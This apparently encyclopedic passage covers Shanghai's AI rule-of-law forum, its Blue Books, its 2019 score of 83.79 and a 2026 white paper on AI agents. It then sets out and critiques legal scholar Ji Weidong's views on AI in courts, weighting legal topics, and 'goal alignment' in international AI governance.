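### The Blue Books and the score of 83.79

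The Law Society used the forum to publish reference works, starting in 2019 with the first Blue Book on AI and the rule of law. Shanghai Information Office's *Blue book on global AI rule of law released* (2019) describes the book as a survey of recent laws around the world, uses of AI in legal work, and cases, with charts and illustrations. The Society wanted it to encourage both legislation and research. Later editions carry the year in the title, and Cui Yadong was chief editor of the 2024 edition.

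On 10 July 2020, during that year's conference, the Society published an assessment that gave China's rule of law in AI a score of 83.79 for 2019. *Shanghai has sound progress in rule of law for AI* (Zhou, 2020) lists the six main factors behind the score: policies and documents, the development of theory, law enforcement, the size of the market, public attention, and the legal environment. The score was for the whole country, despite the headline. Shanghai was one of the six places with the most developed academic research on the subject, along with Beijing, Chongqing, Tianjin, Guangdong and Henan.

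Zhou does not say how the six factors are weighted, and the total depends on the weighting. A country that scored 90 on five factors and 50 on law enforcement would total 83.3 if all six counted equally, close to China's 83.79. If enforcement counted for half and the other five shared the rest, the same country would total 70. Because the weighting can change the total this much, the two decimal places in China's score suggest a precision that such an index cannot have.

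The choice of factors is a bigger weakness. A larger market and more public attention would both raise the score, even if no legislature passed a law and no court decided a case. They may show that a country needs AI law, but they are poor evidence that it has any. The Society was also assessing a system it belongs to. Liao Guoxun, who heads the Party commission above the Society, spoke about the report's subject and compared the rule of law to tracks laid for the train of AI. The assessment did include the criticism that legal theory had fallen behind practice, which is more useful to a reader than the total score.

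### Humanoid robots in 2024 and AI agents in 2026

By 2024 the forum had moved from AI in general to particular products. That year's agenda, which a user reposted on the Chinese portal NetEase, is mostly about humanoid robots. It lists a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court and a senior official of the national prosecution service among the opening speakers. It also lists lawyers and executives from JD, Tencent and Baidu in a discussion with industry. *Oriental Law* had prepared a special issue on humanoid robots, and two contributors were scheduled to chair sessions.

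Shi Weidong of the Law Society, by then also deputy director of the city's expert committee on AI ethics and governance, was to present the forum's Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance (人形机器人治理导则). The organisers allowed six minutes for the presentation, and about as long for the new Blue Book, so the text must have been drafted beforehand and only announced at the forum. The same is probably true of the earlier documents, so "issued by the forum" is weak evidence of who wrote them.

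The third item was a cloud platform to help companies comply with the rules when they trade data. Presenters came from the Law Society, the Shanghai Data Exchange and the company behind a large academic database. Shanghai has set up similar help elsewhere. *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), from the city's broadcaster 看看新闻Knews, describes an advice centre at an AI incubator that guides companies through data security and the filing of algorithms. A small company with no legal department may get more out of services like these than out of principles.

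The "Global AI Governance Rules Map" is a work of legal scholarship from the World AI Conference that readers can easily mistake for one of the Rule of Law Forum's documents. A different forum, on global AI policy and co-hosted by China University of Political Science and Law, launched the map and a research platform at the conference in July 2025, according to China Daily's *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* (2025). The university and the platform released a second version in July 2026, an interactive guide to the AI rules of the main countries and regions, according to CCTV News's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026).

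The conference's AI rule of law forum met on 20 July 2026 to discuss how the law should respond to AI agents. A team at East China University of Political Science and Law released a white paper there with ten principles for agent services, drawing on Chinese policy and on regulation in Singapore, the United States and Australia. The Law Society probably led the forum that year, but CCTV's report on the white paper, *《智能体服务健康发展的法治十原则》白皮书发布*, does not name the organisers.

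The white paper covers an AI agent from development and training until its operator withdraws it. It recommends that providers label their services, ask for consent in layers, and give an agent only the permissions it needs for the task. It also recommends special protection for elderly people and children. Its ten principles include value alignment and green development, and it sets out legal grounds and steps for putting each principle into practice. The paper was offered as a reference for companies and legislators.

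On liability, the 2026 document states that humans bear the final responsibility and that a company may not escape it by pointing to an agent's autonomy. The 2019 document had reached the same result on the ground that AI was weak. The 2026 document keeps it for systems that make decisions by themselves, so the principle is now a choice about who should pay and no longer a description of the technology. It denies the company one excuse against the injured pedestrian, but "humans" covers the designer, the producer, the operator and the user, and the principle alone does not tell a judge which of them should pay.

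## Ji Weidong's part and his views on AI and law

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on the sociology of law, comparative law and digital law. He received his first law degree from Peking University in 1983 and then moved to Japan, where he earned a doctorate at Kyoto University and taught at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008. He returned to China as dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong's law school, a post he held until 2018. According to his university faculty profile, *Ji Weidong*, he is now president of the university's China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies and director of its Center for AI Governance and Law. His early books are about legal procedure, constitutional government and the rule of law. Since 2020 he has also edited volumes on AI and legal change and on computational law, and written a book on the metaverse.

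### Ji's links to the Initiative and the forum

Ji heads the sociology of law branch of the Shanghai Law Society. This is an academic post, since the law school's Chinese profile calls the branch a 研究会, or research association. He is also a consultant to the expert committee of Shanghai's national AI pilot zone, which is part of a central government scheme for trying out AI policy in selected cities.

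These posts make it plausible that somebody asked Ji for comments on one of the Shanghai texts, but no source names him as a drafter of the Initiative. The pilot zone opened in May 2019, eight months after the first release, so his post there cannot explain any role in the 2018 text. When the Security Expert Committee reissued the Initiative in July 2019, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization named the committee's director and deputy director but not its ordinary members, so Ji could have been an ordinary member. His profile makes this less likely, because it lists more than twenty current and former positions but not the committee.

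Shi Weidong (施伟东), the Law Society vice-president who attended the July 2019 meeting, is a different person from Ji Weidong. Their given names are spelled the same in English but differ in Chinese (卫东 for Ji, 伟东 for Shi), and both have posts in the Law Society and an interest in AI.

Two accounts of the Rule of Law Forum do not list Ji as a speaker. *SJTU Scholars Delivered Keynote Speeches at the 2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022), a report by his own law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, names four of his colleagues. They include Kong Xiangjun, whose speech on commercial data was delivered at the forum by a colleague, and Zheng Ge, who spoke about the metaverse at the youth forum. The school did not present the list as complete. The Shanghai Law Society's 2024 programme is stronger evidence that Ji did not speak that year, because it gives every speaker a time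 slot and does not list him. He may have spoken in other years.

The evidence is firmer for a link through *Oriental Law*, the journal that co-sponsored the 2018 seminar. In early 2018 Ji published an article there on judicial power in the age of AI, and in 2019 he published another on the ideas, laws and policies behind AI development. The forum's organizers very probably knew his work, and his ideas could have reached the drafters even if he took no part.

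Ji also spoke on these subjects at universities. Wuhan University School of Law's *The Fifth Lecture of "WeiBo lecture of law"* (2019) announces a talk by him on law and social governance in the age of AI networks. It gives the date as Monday 15 June 2019, which must be a mistake because that day was a Saturday. Tongji Law School's *Prof.JI Weidong Gave an Academic Lecture on Governance and Law* (2021) reports that he lectured on governance and law in digital society to more than 200 teachers and students in Shanghai in November 2021.

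### Legal argumentation and the automated court

Ji set out his views on AI in the courts in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argumentation in the Age of AI"), published in the last 2019 issue of the law journal 法学研究. The article depends on a distinction between interpreting the law and arguing about it. An invented case shows the difference. A shopkeeper's lease ends on 31 December. In October the landlord tells her she can stay another year, so she pays to refit the shop. In December he changes his mind and wants her out.

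Interpretation in the traditional sense is deduction. If the rule is that a tenant must leave when the lease ends, and this lease has ended, then the shopkeeper must leave. A computer can do this easily. Legal argumentation (法律议论) starts when the shopkeeper replies that the landlord's promise ought to count. Ji takes his account of legal argumentation from the Japanese philosopher Inoue Tatsuo (井上达夫). In this account, the parties argue only about what is in dispute and only with those who disagree, anyone who objects must give reasons, and both sides may appeal to ideas they already share. A conclusion is justified when nobody has a further objection.

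Ji expects AI to help courts treat like cases alike and to make their rulings easier to predict. He also sees a danger in it, because a system trained on past judgments settles in advance which questions and arguments matter. That leaves the parties less to argue or bargain about and the judge less discretion. If few tenants in the old cases had relied on a spoken promise, the system might dismiss the shopkeeper's best argument as irrelevant, making the hearing a formality.

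Ji calls the result a paradox. Courts adopt algorithms to keep personal judgment out of rulings, but if nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its results, the ruling again depends on something the parties cannot check. Bias is part of the same problem, because statistics from thousands of cases can correct one judge's odd decision but preserve a mistake that most judges made. Ji adds that Chinese judicial data was of poor quality and inconsistent in format, so a system could keep repeating its errors.

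Some of the article's technical claims are out of date. In 2019 Ji wrote that machines lacked common sense, could not connect words with the world, and were fit only for single, fairly elementary tasks. Judges in Shanghai now adopt most of the documents that the city courts' AI assistant drafts. This progress makes his warning about empty hearings more pressing, because judges have more reason to accept a draft without listening to the parties when the draft is good.

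### Topics, values and weights

Ji was open to AI in the courts. He wanted lawyers to describe legal argument precisely enough for a computer to follow, and proposed several steps.

The first is a debate protocol based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of arguments into parts such as a claim, the facts, the grounds for the claim and possible rebuttals. Each party chooses from a fixed list of moves: claim, concede, deny, cite a rule, offer an argument, rebut one or withdraw. This gives the system a record of which points remain in dispute.

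The next step is a catalogue of legal topics, meaning the stock points that lawyers appeal to. Ji reproduces a list of 64 that the German scholar Gerhard Struck published in 1971. It includes "no one may be judge in their own case", "doubt favours the accused" and, for indivisible things, "draw lots". The shopkeeper would rely on topic 39, that trust deserves protection, and the landlord on topic 63, the certainty of the law. More detailed rules govern how each topic applies. One of them, for people who go back on their word, compares the loss to the person who relied on the promise with the loss to the person who made it. Ji admits that the catalogue is a "subjective hypothesis" (主观假说), though he thinks people always need such hypotheses to organise uncertain information.

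When two topics conflict, the system needs a weight for each. For this, Ji draws on the Japanese scholar Hirata (平田勇人), who treats a legal value judgment as a function of the lawyer and the legal environment. In a civil case, the function has four components: fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. The system scores each separately, then combines the scores, giving some more weight than others.

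Suppose a court in the shopkeeper's case scores each outcome from 0 to 10 on trust and on legal certainty. All figures in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Trust | Certainty | Total if trust has weight 0.6 | Total if trust has weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper stays | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Landlord takes the shop back | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

The shopkeeper wins with the first set of weights and loses with the second, on the same facts and scores. She wins if the weight on trust is above about 0.42. Whoever sets that weight decides how far the law protects tenants against owners, which is a political question. Normally a legislature would debate it in public or a judge would answer it in a reasoned judgment, but in software it can look like a technical setting.

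Ji proposes deriving the weights from data. He suggests counting how often courts cite a principle and how often it comes up in the media and online, or measuring how closely each topic is connected to others, much as Google ranks web pages by their links. He points to a study in which Fowler and colleagues ranked 26,681 American judgments this way, using the citations between them.

Ji's worked example shows how much a topic's rank depends on the method used to calculate it. The example has six topics, A to F, and seven links between them. By number of links, C ranks first with four, ahead of D and E with three each. Ji then applies a method that gives more weight to links with well-connected topics and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. He reports that D and E come first with 1.00 and C third with 0.89. But 0.89 is C's score after only one round (8 divided by 9). When the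 calculation is completed, C also scores 1.00 and ties with D and E. The error does not affect the theory.

Even a correct calculation would measure only how often people use a topic, and a principle that rarely applies can matter a great deal when it does. Weights based on media counts would be worse, because they would build into the court's software a mistake that Ji warns about in the same article. Following the American judge Stephen Breyer, he says that people exaggerate dramatic risks and overlook larger ones.

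The best defence of Ji's scheme is that judges already weigh values, often without admitting it, and the parties can challenge a weight they can see. This defence holds only if the court discloses the weights and lets the shopkeeper argue that they are wrong for her case. Ji wants court systems to leave room for argument, and he wants legal experts to intervene in the machine's learning and supervise it. He does not say who would choose the experts or what would happen if they disagreed about the weights.

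He also draws a more theoretical reason for leaving room from an old puzzle about a teacher of rhetoric. A student agrees to pay the second half of his fees when he wins his first case. He never pays, and the teacher sues. If the student wins, the judgment frees him from paying but the contract requires it. If he loses, the judgment requires him to pay but the contract does not. Ji compares this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The comparison is loose, because a court can rule for the student and let the teacher sue again, but it illustrates Ji's point that a closed set of rules can run into contradictions that someone has to resolve from outside.

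### "Goal alignment" without shared values

By 2026 Ji had turned from AI in the courtroom to the international control of AI. *Why AI Governance is a Marathon*, a United Nations University blog post of 26 May 2026, summarises a keynote at Tech Week Shanghai by Ji, who co-chairs the board of the university's Global AI Network. His starting point was that AI is developing faster than the institutions that govern it. The post cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded over 55 per cent more AI-related safety incidents in 2025 than in 2024.

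Many proposals for AI safety aim at value alignment, which means making AI systems act on human values. Ji objected to using one set of values for the whole world. He argued that moral and political traditions differ too much, and that trying to impose a single ethical framework would be weak in theory and cause conflict between states. He preferred "goal alignment", under which AI systems must be predictable, auditable, controllable and safe in every jurisdiction, whatever ethical views prevail there.

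Ji divided the work among three groups. Governments would set the legal minimum, including safety thresholds for sending data abroad, lists of restricted data, accountability for algorithms and real-time oversight. Companies would put these rules into practice through engineering and internal audits, using technical standards such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. International organisations would harmonise the standards and arrange cross-border certification. He thought none of the European, American and Chinese approaches was sufficient alone.

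In an article for the business news site Caixin on 15 June 2026, he also called for a dedicated law on AI agents to guard against social risks while the technology changes quickly. His proposal goes further than the Shanghai texts of 2018 and 2019, which are all soft law.

Procedure alone cannot achieve everything Ji expects of it. A system can be predictable and auditable and still be unfair, as a lender's fully explained scoring system can be. Control also raises the question of who has it. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent on the company's account to send evidence of fraud to a journalist. If "controllable" means that the employer has final authority, the agent refuses, and if it means that the user does, the agent sends the evidence. Writing a rule for this case means choosing between loyalty to an employer and the public's interest in exposing fraud. UNU's summary itself ends with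 the hope that AI governance will preserve "human agency", which is also a value.

A more modest version of the idea is sound. Countries that disagree about free speech or privacy can still agree that AI systems should keep logs, that developers should report accidents, and that someone must be able to switch a system off. Such an agreement would be useful and would probably come sooner than one on ethics. But each country would still have to decide what its auditors should look for.

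The 2026 position also seems at odds with the 2019 article, where Ji agreed with the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman that legal thinking makes no sense without value judgments. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a national court can draw on a shared body of law when it ranks values, and the world as a whole has much less of one. Ji also leaned towards procedure in 2019, when he took his highest legal values from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller's tests of good law, such as that rules be public, clear, stable and not retroactive, leave most of the content of the rules open.

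Ji's patience is harder to defend. He compared AI governance to a marathon and pointed out that the legal and corporate systems that followed the Industrial Revolution took decades to settle. That is a fair description of the past, but slow adjustment is safe only if people can repair the harm done in the meantime. Ji was speaking about superintelligence, and many researchers doubt that people could repair the harm it might cause.

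The terms Ji used in 2026 had already appeared in the national Governance Principles of 2019, from the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, which called for AI that is controllable, auditable and traceable. The Principles included these qualities alongside commitments to particular values, while Ji presents them as something countries can agree on when they disagree about values.

The Shanghai Initiative also matches Ji's views only in part. Its headings on clear responsibilities, transparent supervision and open cooperation fit his approach well, and its call for worldwide standards is close to the task he gives international organisations. But "people first", "fair algorithms" and "peaceful use" are commitments about what AI should be for, and he thinks the world cannot rely on agreement of that kind. The similarities are too common in AI policy to suggest that he helped write the Initiative.

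The 2018 text was more specific about the most advanced systems than Ji was in 2026. It included a principle on self-improvement and self-replication, while UNU's account of his keynote mentions neither process and gives safety thresholds only for moving data across borders. A company could meet those thresholds and still build a system that designs its own successor, with no outside assessment unless governments used Ji's "real-time oversight" for that purpose.
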